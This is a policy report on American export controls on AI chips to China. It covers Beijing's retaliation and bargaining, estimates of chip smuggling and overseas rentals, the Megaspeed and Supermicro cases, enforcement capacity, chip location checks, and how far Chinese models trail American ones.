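China took its first major action against an American chipmaker in May 2023. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, said Micron's products had failed a security review and barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying them. The regulator published no technical evidence. Micron was an easy target because Chinese customers could buy similar memory from South Korean suppliers or China's own CXMT.

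Nvidia was harder to replace, and Beijing moved against it more gradually. In December 2024, a week after the BIS rule on memory, the market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking equipment maker. China had approved the deal in 2020 on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms, which American export controls later made difficult. The regulator announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025, during trade talks between American and Chinese officials in Madrid.

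The campaign against the H20 began on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell it again. The Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a "backdoor" through which someone could track it or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied that it did. The regulator's concern had some basis, since it could point to American lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips, but it gave no sign of having found a backdoor. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act with this year's defence bill, Beijing will have a better argument for caution.

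Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20 and, in September, another chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. They also reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. With the H200, Beijing first asked companies to pause their orders and later approved imports case by case. This lets Beijing supply the developers that most need American chips while reserving other orders for Huawei and its Chinese rivals. The restrictions hurt Chinese AI companies, which must often use weaker chips or wait.

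Beijing has been paying for an alternative since long before the American controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, added 204 billion in 2019 and another 344 billion in May 2024:

139 + 204 + 344 = 687 billion yuan, or about $95 billion

The fund buys shares in chip companies, so the total is not directly comparable with American grants. It raised its first two rounds before October 2022, so American controls did not start China's drive for self-sufficiency. But the third round was as large as the first two together, and the controls gave private Chinese companies a new reason to buy from the companies the fund had invested in. Local governments also offer cheap land, tax breaks and, in some places, cheaper electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips.

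### How the controls became bargaining chips

The Trump administration began to trade security controls for economic concessions in 2025. In May the two governments agreed in Geneva to lower their tariffs, but the United States soon complained that China was still holding back rare earths. In response, it stopped sales of chip design software and other goods to China. After talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up rare-earth licences, and in early July the United States let the software companies resume sales.

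The H20 followed within two weeks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had included the chip in the trade deal over magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it a negotiating chip. These statements showed Beijing that Washington would bargain over its export controls, even those it had justified by security alone.

BIS issued its affiliates rule at the end of September 2025. It subjected any company at least half-owned by organisations on the Entity List or certain other American lists to the same licence requirements as its owners. Stakes were added together, so the rule applied to a firm if one listed company held 30% of it and another held 25%. The rule was meant to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries with different names. It also covered some companies outside China, including the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, whose owner was Chinese.

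China announced its wider rare earth controls less than two weeks later. Officials had probably been working on such complicated controls for months, so the affiliates rule may have affected the timing more than the content. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, then met Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year, and China did the same with its October controls.

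The two sides described the deal differently. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) said that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on critical minerals and end its retaliation against American chipmakers. But China kept the licences it had introduced in April 2025. In May 2026 they still tightly restricted some exports, and the White House tacitly accepted in a new statement that the licensing system would stay, according to Aaj TV's *White House gets small rare earth win*.

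The truce was due to expire in November 2026, but the governments agreed in September to extend it by two months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) therefore keeps the affiliates rule on hold through 10 January 2027. The notice gives no security reason for the delay. China extended the suspension of its October controls to the same date.

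The truce has not stopped other retaliation. On 5 August 2026 China tightened its controls on drones, banned six American organisations from dealing with anyone in China and opened a security review of imported printers and copiers. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) explains most of this as a response to American restrictions on Chinese telecoms, drones and other equipment. The Commerce Ministry called its measures "overall restrained", and they left the main mineral suspensions in place, which suggests that Beijing was holding back its strongest means of retaliation.

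### The three meetings of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, but announced no agreement on AI chips.

At the May meeting, the United States and China agreed to create bodies to manage trade and investment. The White House said that China would address American concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. S&P Global (2026) reports that Beijing's follow-up statements did not mention this promise. Trump talked about using arms sales to Taiwan as leverage in negotiations, but this did not amount to an agreement with Xi.

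In September Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. Xi also wanted the United States to say that it "opposes" Taiwanese independence, not just that it "does not support" it. The stronger word would put Washington closer to Beijing's position. *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026) found no sign that Trump planned to adopt it. Taiwan's deputy foreign minister said American policy had not changed, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. Taiwan policy unchanged after Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

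Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the remote access rule took effect. Xi told Trump that the United States should "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump replied that it did not support Taiwanese independence, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This is a Chinese state account, but Trump's reported reply matches the established American position. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship. China's statement did not mention chip controls, rare earths or the truce.

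Some analysts think China gained time from the meetings. In AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters analysis, Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group said Beijing had gained an easing of the technology embargo and more room on Taiwan. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said China had learned to carry out its promises step by step. That fits its record by November, when its soybean purchases were on track but rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the 2025 trade war.

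### China's response to the November rule

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States "insist[s] on going its own way". A senior official told CNN that American officials expected Beijing to wait until Trump had left China before acting, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*.

On 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, China extended the suspension of its ban on gallium and germanium exports. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese Commerce Ministry institute, described the extension as continued goodwill. In December 2024, by contrast, China retaliated for a BIS rule within a day.

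Beijing may be waiting for a better moment. The truce expires on 10 January and the gallium suspension on 27 January, both before the February deadline for data centres that already serve Chinese companies. China can therefore still try to change the rule before it has its full effect. Trump and Xi are also due to meet at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, and Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected them to continue their talks there.

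### Can China force Washington to relax its controls?

Some American concessions followed Chinese pressure, which suggests that the pressure sometimes works. But those concessions may have had other causes, and Nvidia was lobbying for several of the same changes.

| American step | Chinese pressure | Other explanations | Does pressure explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resumed sales of chip design software, July 2025 | Slow rare-earth licences | Losses for American software companies | Largely |
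| Allowed H20 sales again, July 2025 | Slow rare-earth licences | Nvidia's lobbying; hope of keeping China dependent | Partly |
| Suspended the affiliates rule, November 2025 | The October rare earth rules | Complaints about disrupted supply chains | Largely |
| Opened H200 licensing, January 2026 | Threat that the truce might fail | Nvidia's lobbying; the 25% charge | Probably little |
| Delayed action against Megaspeed, May to November 2026 | Fear of retaliation | Lutnick's support for chip sales | Partly |
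| Issued the remote access rule, November 2026 | The truce was close to expiry | The scandal over Huang's resignation | No, Washington tightened its controls |

The affiliates rule is the best evidence of Chinese leverage, because BIS gave it up just after issuing it, in a direct exchange with matching dates. Trump's defence of the delay over Megaspeed also points to such leverage.

The H200 decision was the most valuable concession, but pressure from Beijing is a poor explanation for it, since Beijing then told Chinese companies not to buy the chip. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, but if so, it failed. The remote access rule is further evidence that China cannot generally force concessions, because Washington adopted it while rare earths were still scarce and Trump was about to visit China.

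China has been most successful at delaying new restrictions and reversing recent ones. It has not made Washington abandon the October 2022 controls or let it buy the best chips. Its leverage should shrink as other countries open rare-earth refineries, though these take years to build. If the United States weakens the remote access rule in return for another extension of the truce in January, the case that China has leverage over the controls will be considerably stronger.

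## Smuggling, rented computing and enforcement

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably moved several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China. Chinese companies may now rent even more computing power from data centres abroad than those chips provide. A front company that ordered chips from TSMC may have supplied Huawei with a similar amount of computing power. American prosecutors have brought some large cases, but BIS has few staff to track chips after their first sale. The two biggest smuggling allegations remain unproven.

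### How restricted chips reach Chinese companies

Most smuggling starts with an ordinary sale. A company in a third country, often in Southeast Asia, buys servers that it says it will use there, and intermediaries send some or all of them on to China. Chinese law does not forbid their resale, so buyers there can shop fairly openly. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though sellers may exaggerate.

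A Chinese company can also rent chips that stay abroad. Until November 2026, this was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models in data centres there and take the models home.

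Front companies can also order new chips from a foundry by presenting the design as their own. The foundry then makes the chips without knowing who will use them.

Outsiders often can't tell which of these is happening. According to Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Chinese financing filings indicate that Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China. According to the filings, a drone distributor owns the servers, and the seller was part of an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes this.

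### How many chips smugglers have moved

In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) guessed that only hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year (CNAS 2023). In a 2025 study, it estimated that about 140,000 had reached China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers simulated smuggling through small orders by shell companies and large orders by cloud companies acting as fronts. They based the number and size of the orders on news reports where they could.

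Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate, 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI reached this number by combining two calculations:

- Diversion: it added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced the total for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it for cases that nobody had discovered. The result was about 530,000.
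- Resale: it multiplied the probable number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sold in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who did without a dealer. The result was about 700,000.

The diversion estimate depends mostly on how much smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI thinks the share is probably about 25%, but could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. If every known allegation were true, those extremes would give very different totals:

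282,000 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 350,000

282,000 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 2.8 million

Allegations against people connected to the server maker Supermicro account for 141,000 of the 282,000, and those against Megaspeed for another 111,000. Together they make up almost 90% of the total, so a court ruling or a reliable audit in either case could change the estimate a good deal.

The highest figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip production. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had ended up in China. The figure excludes the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for Chinese customers. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) repeated it in December and explained part of the firm's method. SemiAnalysis compares the number of chips leaving factories with the number it can find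 in data centres outside China, and has consistently found fewer in the data centres.

A gigawatt is a unit of electrical power, so the number of chips depends on the model and on what else the figure includes. An eight-chip H200 server draws roughly 10 kilowatts and a B200 server about 14. If the 1.5 gigawatts (1.5 million kilowatts) covers whole servers:

- all H200s: 1,500,000 ÷ 10 × 8 = 1.2 million chips, or 1.2 million H100-equivalents
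- all B200s: 1,500,000 ÷ 14 × 8 ≈ 860,000 chips, or about 1.9 million H100-equivalents

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts the 1.5 gigawatts to as many as 1.5 million chips by assuming one kilowatt per chip. If the 1.5 gigawatts also includes cooling for the building, all these numbers are too high.

Trade statistics provide separate evidence of possible smuggling through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Epoch AI's Juniewicz. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. The gap does not prove smuggling, because two countries can record the same legal shipment differently.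 For instance, if a Malaysian company sends servers to China through Singapore, Malaysia may list Singapore as the destination.

Nanos and colleagues found a much larger mismatch for Taiwan. China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports server exports to China. They acknowledge that this category includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. Their price data are better evidence, because servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server.

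| Estimate | Period | Original figure | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | About 100,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 378,000 chips | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 466,000 chips | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |
| Juniewicz | 2024–2025, Malaysia only | $3.2 billion | About 180,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | To late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | About 1.2–1.9 million |

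The ChinaTalk figure comes from an analyst at the policy newsletter, who extended the CNAS model to 2025. Epoch AI's figure is higher mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were Blackwells, each of which counts as more than two H100s.

Much of the remaining gap between the Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis estimates arises because they run to different dates. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 480,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. At the same pace, they would have moved about 420,000 more by mid-November 2026, bringing the total to nearly 1.1 million, just below the bottom of the SemiAnalysis range. Epoch AI may also miss undiscovered smuggling because it starts from known cases, whereas SemiAnalysis may overcount by including chips that are sitting in warehouses or in data centres it doesn't know about. A total of around a million by late 2026 is consistent with both estimates,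 but the true number could plausibly be half or twice that.

### Renting abroad

These estimates all exclude rented chips. In October 2026, the Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the South China Morning Post, reported a forecast that remote access would give Chinese companies about 1 million H100-equivalents that year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power, and thinks that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under American licences by early November.

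The October forecast predates the American rule of 19 November on remote access. Rentals should be easier to stop than smuggling, because a data centre is hard to hide and its owner needs lenders and a steady supply of new chips. Nvidia had already told its overseas cloud partners that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese customers, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

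The new rule seems to have had an effect within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries, that banks paused loans for related projects, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Some of those chips could end up with smugglers, since sellers in a hurry have less reason to question buyers.

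Chinese companies can still build data centres in the United States and use them from China. In a letter of 12 November, senators asked the Commerce Department to deal with Chinese companies' American subsidiaries, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

### Sophgo, TSMC and Huawei

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chips and found a die that TSMC had made. American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. TSMC told the US government about a possible violation and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency company Bitmain. TSMC had made chips for Sophgo that matched the one in Huawei's product. Sophgo denied having any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei.

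The quantities were very large. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and Huawei had them all. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, told Reuters that the number was close to 3 million. Huawei's later 910C chip combines two dies and has about 80% of the peak speed of an H100. Two million dies would therefore be enough for:

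2,000,000 ÷ 2 × 0.8 = 800,000 H100-equivalents

Huawei would have got fewer working chips than that, because packaging ruins some dies and every chip needs high-bandwidth memory. Even so, this one customer may have supplied China with about as much computing power as Epoch AI estimates was smuggled in total by the end of 2025.

The US government responded mainly by tightening the rules. In November 2024 it ordered TSMC to stop making advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. In January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List and issued the foundry due diligence rule.

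Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, so a fine of that size would require at least $500 million of orders. In June 2025, CNAS wrote that TSMC was still under investigation, and no penalty had become public by early December 2026. BIS would have to base a fine on what TSMC knew or should have known. TSMC reported the problem itself, which counts in its favour, but a little-known designer was ordering very large numbers of chips that closely resembled Huawei's.

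### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. From 2023 to November 2025 it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, reports that Bloomberg and The New York Times have described Megaspeed as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia.

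Megaspeed has close links to China. Alibaba reportedly lent it money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Reporters who visited its Singapore office in 2025 found two employees. Megaspeed would have needed licences for its chips if its ultimate parent were Chinese, but C4ADS found the ownership opaque and said only that some owners may have ties to China.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) published a timeline of the Megaspeed investigation on 16 November. Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

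Whether Megaspeed sent chips to China is still in dispute. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg that they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all the chips, but did not say how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

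A report in late November placed one of Nvidia's newest systems, a rack with 72 Blackwell chips, at a Shanghai site linked to Megaspeed. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese manufacturer, said it had shipped the rack to Malaysia under licence as a sample in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). How it reached China is unconfirmed. If the report is right, someone diverted at least one restricted system, but one rack is weak evidence about the other 50,000 chips.

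Singapore's police found no offence, but they warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Investigations continue. No charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed were publicly known by 11 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

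### The resignation and return of Nvidia's chief executive

Chinese companies can get around American chip controls by buying smuggled chips or renting computing power abroad. "Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority", a 2025 paper from the Center for a New American Security, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The range is wide because smuggling is hard to measure. American prosecutors have charged people with sending Nvidia chips to China through third countries, including Malaysia and Thailand. Renting is harder to restrict because the controls mainly cover the export of chips, not remote access to chips in data centres outside China.

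Patel and colleagues believe smuggling was the real reason he resigned, but they offer no direct evidence. The affair and the board's investigation are enough to explain his resignation.

Nvidia's board first rejected Jensen Huang's offer to return, then voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate him. President Trump had publicly called for his reinstatement and took credit for it. According to *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026), Trump said Attorney General Todd Blanche had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang. Earlier that month, Blanche had said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion on whether Alice Huang was a spy. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reported that Trump also urged Nvidia to keep investigating its own compliance with export controls.

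For years Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting the company's AI chips to China. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December, he told senators he now believed, "regretfully", that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia follows the rules but cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain.

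He also testified that he learned of the government's Megaspeed investigation in 2024. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to inspect some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. This makes it harder for Nvidia to argue that it had no warning. If Nvidia learned of Megaspeed's reluctance shortly before June 2025, it cut off sales quickly, but it has more to explain if it knew months earlier and kept selling. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what the company knew.

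After Singapore detained Alice Huang, Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce officials investigating Megaspeed. The Justice Department later took over the case, and Commerce paused its inquiry at Justice's request. House Democrats have asked whether Nvidia's contact influenced these decisions. So far only the order of events suggests that it did, and Justice would normally lead a criminal case anyway.

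### The Supermicro prosecution

The largest American prosecution for chip smuggling began in March 2026. A federal indictment accuses three people of conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to Chinese customers in 2024 and 2025, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2026). One of them, Liaw, co-founded the American server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). The other two, Chang and Sun, also had ties to the company. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro or name it in the indictment.

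The prosecutors say the defendants sold the servers to a company in Southeast Asia, and a network of brokers sent most of them on to China. Press reports identify the buyer as OBON, a firm in Bangkok. Grunewald points out that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Comparing the order with the buyer's buildings could have revealed this mismatch.

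The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the buyer received. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth of servers reaching China, in April and May 2025. FDD gives $150 million for the same two months. Epoch AI infers from other passages in the indictment that prosecutors believe at least half of the chips reached China.

No verdict in the Supermicro case had become public by early December 2026. Prosecutors have had more success with smaller cases. Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling Nvidia chips. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s in that case, with about 1% of the computing power in the Supermicro case.

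In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million. The chief executive of Aperia, one of Nvidia's first official cloud partners in the region, is accused of running a smuggling operation and has pleaded not guilty.

### Staff, inspections and penalties

BIS had a budget of $191 million in 2025 for all its work, from missile parts to chips. The White House asked for $313 million for the following year, and Congress granted $235 million. In 2025 BIS spent about $55 million on enforcement. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from just three cases that journalists uncovered.

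BIS is especially short of people abroad. In 2025 it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. Export control officers also depend on the host government, whose police can enter buildings that American agents can't. The Megaspeed inspection needed Singapore's help and took place at least five months after the investigation began.

Washington has therefore asked other governments to do more of the checking. In March 2025 it asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country (Fortune, 2025). That July, Malaysia began requiring a permit to export or transship American AI chips. Permits help only if customs officers can recognise the servers, which smugglers label as tea or toys.

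The Justice and Commerce Departments say their enforcement record is "extremely strong". Under the second Trump administration, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling. The departments say fines in all export control cases are 18 times higher than under the Biden administration, but give no dollar amounts. One or two large settlements could account for most of an increase that large.

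Higher fines may still be too low to deter smugglers. Smuggled servers can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so a smuggler who buys $100 million of them might gain $50 million to $100 million before expenses. The maximum civil fine would be $200 million. If BIS caught and fined one smuggler in four:

$200 million × 0.25 = $50 million

The average fine would cancel out the profit only at the low end, and only if BIS always imposed the maximum and collected it. Many smugglers use shell companies with few assets. Prison sentences of up to 20 years are a better deterrent, but mostly for people American authorities can arrest.

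CNAS therefore recommends paying whistleblowers a share of any fine, as American securities regulators do. Employees can see servers leaving a warehouse that an inspector visits only once a year. CNAS also wants sellers to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip changes hands abroad. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that only certified distributors sell chips and that approved shipping companies carry them under digital documents that are harder to forge.

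Enforcement also depends on how much the administration wants it. The Commerce Department held off on restricting Megaspeed for months, partly to avoid trouble with Beijing. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between a deal with China and robust enforcement, and predicts an outcome between the two. On 20 November Trump promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that put data centres in other countries, but gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials.

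### Taiwan's own controls

In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, to its list of organisations that need special approval to receive strategic high-tech goods. American rules already stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei, so the listing mattered more for smaller Taiwanese companies that sell materials and equipment or help build factories. It also gave Taiwan's prosecutors a domestic law to use in cases they would previously have had to leave to Washington.

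The listing would not have stopped the Sophgo orders, because Sophgo was not on the list. Any list of names has this weakness, which is why restrictions under the American foundry rule depend on the chip as well as the customer.

Taiwan's prosecutors have been tougher on people who steal TSMC's secrets than on those who smuggle finished chips, but that may be changing. According to the blog of SoftwareSeni, a software company, Taiwan began to crack down on smuggling in 2026 and carried out a raid in the port city of Keelung. Taiwan is well placed to help stop smuggling because its companies assemble most AI servers and know each server's first destination.

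### Chips that report their location

Inspectors could do much more if a chip could prove where it was. CNAS proposes doing this with software that exchanges coded messages between the chip and a server at a known place. Each chip has a secret key, so another chip can't answer for it. The server measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which sets a limit on the distance:

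maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 400 kilometres away and cannot be in China. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a response from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. BIS could use slow responses to decide which customers to visit first, although they do not prove that a chip is in China, because a busy network also causes delays.

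The method could have settled much of the argument over Megaspeed within a day, without anyone counting chips in warehouses. It would not address rentals, because a rented chip is where its owner says it is. Smugglers could also keep chips offline, though a chip that stopped responding would look suspicious.

Nvidia opposes compulsory tracking. In August 2025 its chief security officer argued that a built-in "kill switch" or backdoor would give hackers a way into important computer systems and damage trust in American technology. The hacking risk is a good argument against a switch that lets outsiders turn off a chip, but a weaker one against location checks, which don't require the ability to control the chip. The concern about trust is more serious, since China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about backdoors, and customers elsewhere may not want the US government to know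 where their computers are.

In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed location software that customers could choose to install. This shows that location tracking is technically feasible, but a smuggler would not install the software.

The Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory. As introduced in May 2025, the bill gave companies six months to add the checks to controlled chips before export, and required exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. The act is part of this year's defence bill, which had not become law by 9 December 2026. It would help mainly with future sales, because chips already in China will not have the checks unless Nvidia can add them through software updates.

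## Whether the controls slow Chinese AI and chipmaking

The best downloadable Chinese AI models trail the best public American ones by about three to ten months, depending on the test. The hardware gap is much wider. The United States has roughly seven times as much AI computing power as China, and Huawei's main AI chip for 2026 has half the power of one that Nvidia began selling in 2022. American controls probably explain much of the hardware gap. Their effect on Chinese models is smaller and harder to measure, partly because Chinese developers use many smuggled and rented chips.

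### How far Chinese models trail

Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so outsiders can test the models freely. Researchers usually express the gap between open models like these and closed models, which users can reach only through their developers, as a length of time. They find the date when a closed model first scored at least as high as the open model.

By that method, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind Anthropic's Claude models on 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index of general ability on which Kimi scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, had since scored 368.

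The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so a measurement taken just before or after a release can be misleading. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi was within three points of the best public model on another index at its launch in October. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 seventeen days later.

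An average over several releases is steadier than a figure from a single release. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models had lagged by an average of four months on its index, which combines many tests. The difference in scores was about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Open models do worse in cybersecurity, which matters more to the security case for controls than most other skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis by Barry for Epoch AI, ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that two other Chinese models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Chinese developers therefore seem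 to have caught up somewhat while the chip controls were in force.

The measured gap also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. *How far behind are open models?* combined 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten months on the private ones. The private tests are probably more accurate, because developers can train their models towards public questions, sometimes by accident.

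| Test | Chinese model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | Average of the best open models | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |

All these comparisons leave out models that American companies have built but not released. Raschka notes that these companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If American developers hold a model back for four months and Chinese developers for one, a public gap of three months means a real gap of six. The comparisons also leave out closed Chinese models, and the gap would be smaller if any of those beat Kimi.

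Test scores also don't measure how many people a developer can serve. Two companies may have equally good models even if one has enough chips for a hundred million users and the other has enough for ten million.

Some writers expect the gap to grow. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months. Parekh (2026) gave the same figure in *AI* and noted that Washington and American AI companies had moved simultaneously against smuggling, rentals and the copying of American models' outputs.

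### China's share of computing power

The United States has received about 72% of the AI computing power installed worldwide since 2022 and China about 10% (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), a ratio of about seven to one. *America and China*, an essay in the Hoover Institution's *Freedom Frequency*, also puts the ratio at seven to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at nine to one.

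China's total AI computing capacity is uncertain because many owners say little about their data centres. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large installations, covered only 10% to 20% of the country's capacity and suggested that American controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive.

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units to estimate how much power the computers used, then worked out which Huawei chips had been available when each building opened. They estimated that the site had 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. It is probably one of China's largest AI data centres, but Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.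 A data centre's size matters because developers train the largest models on many closely connected chips.

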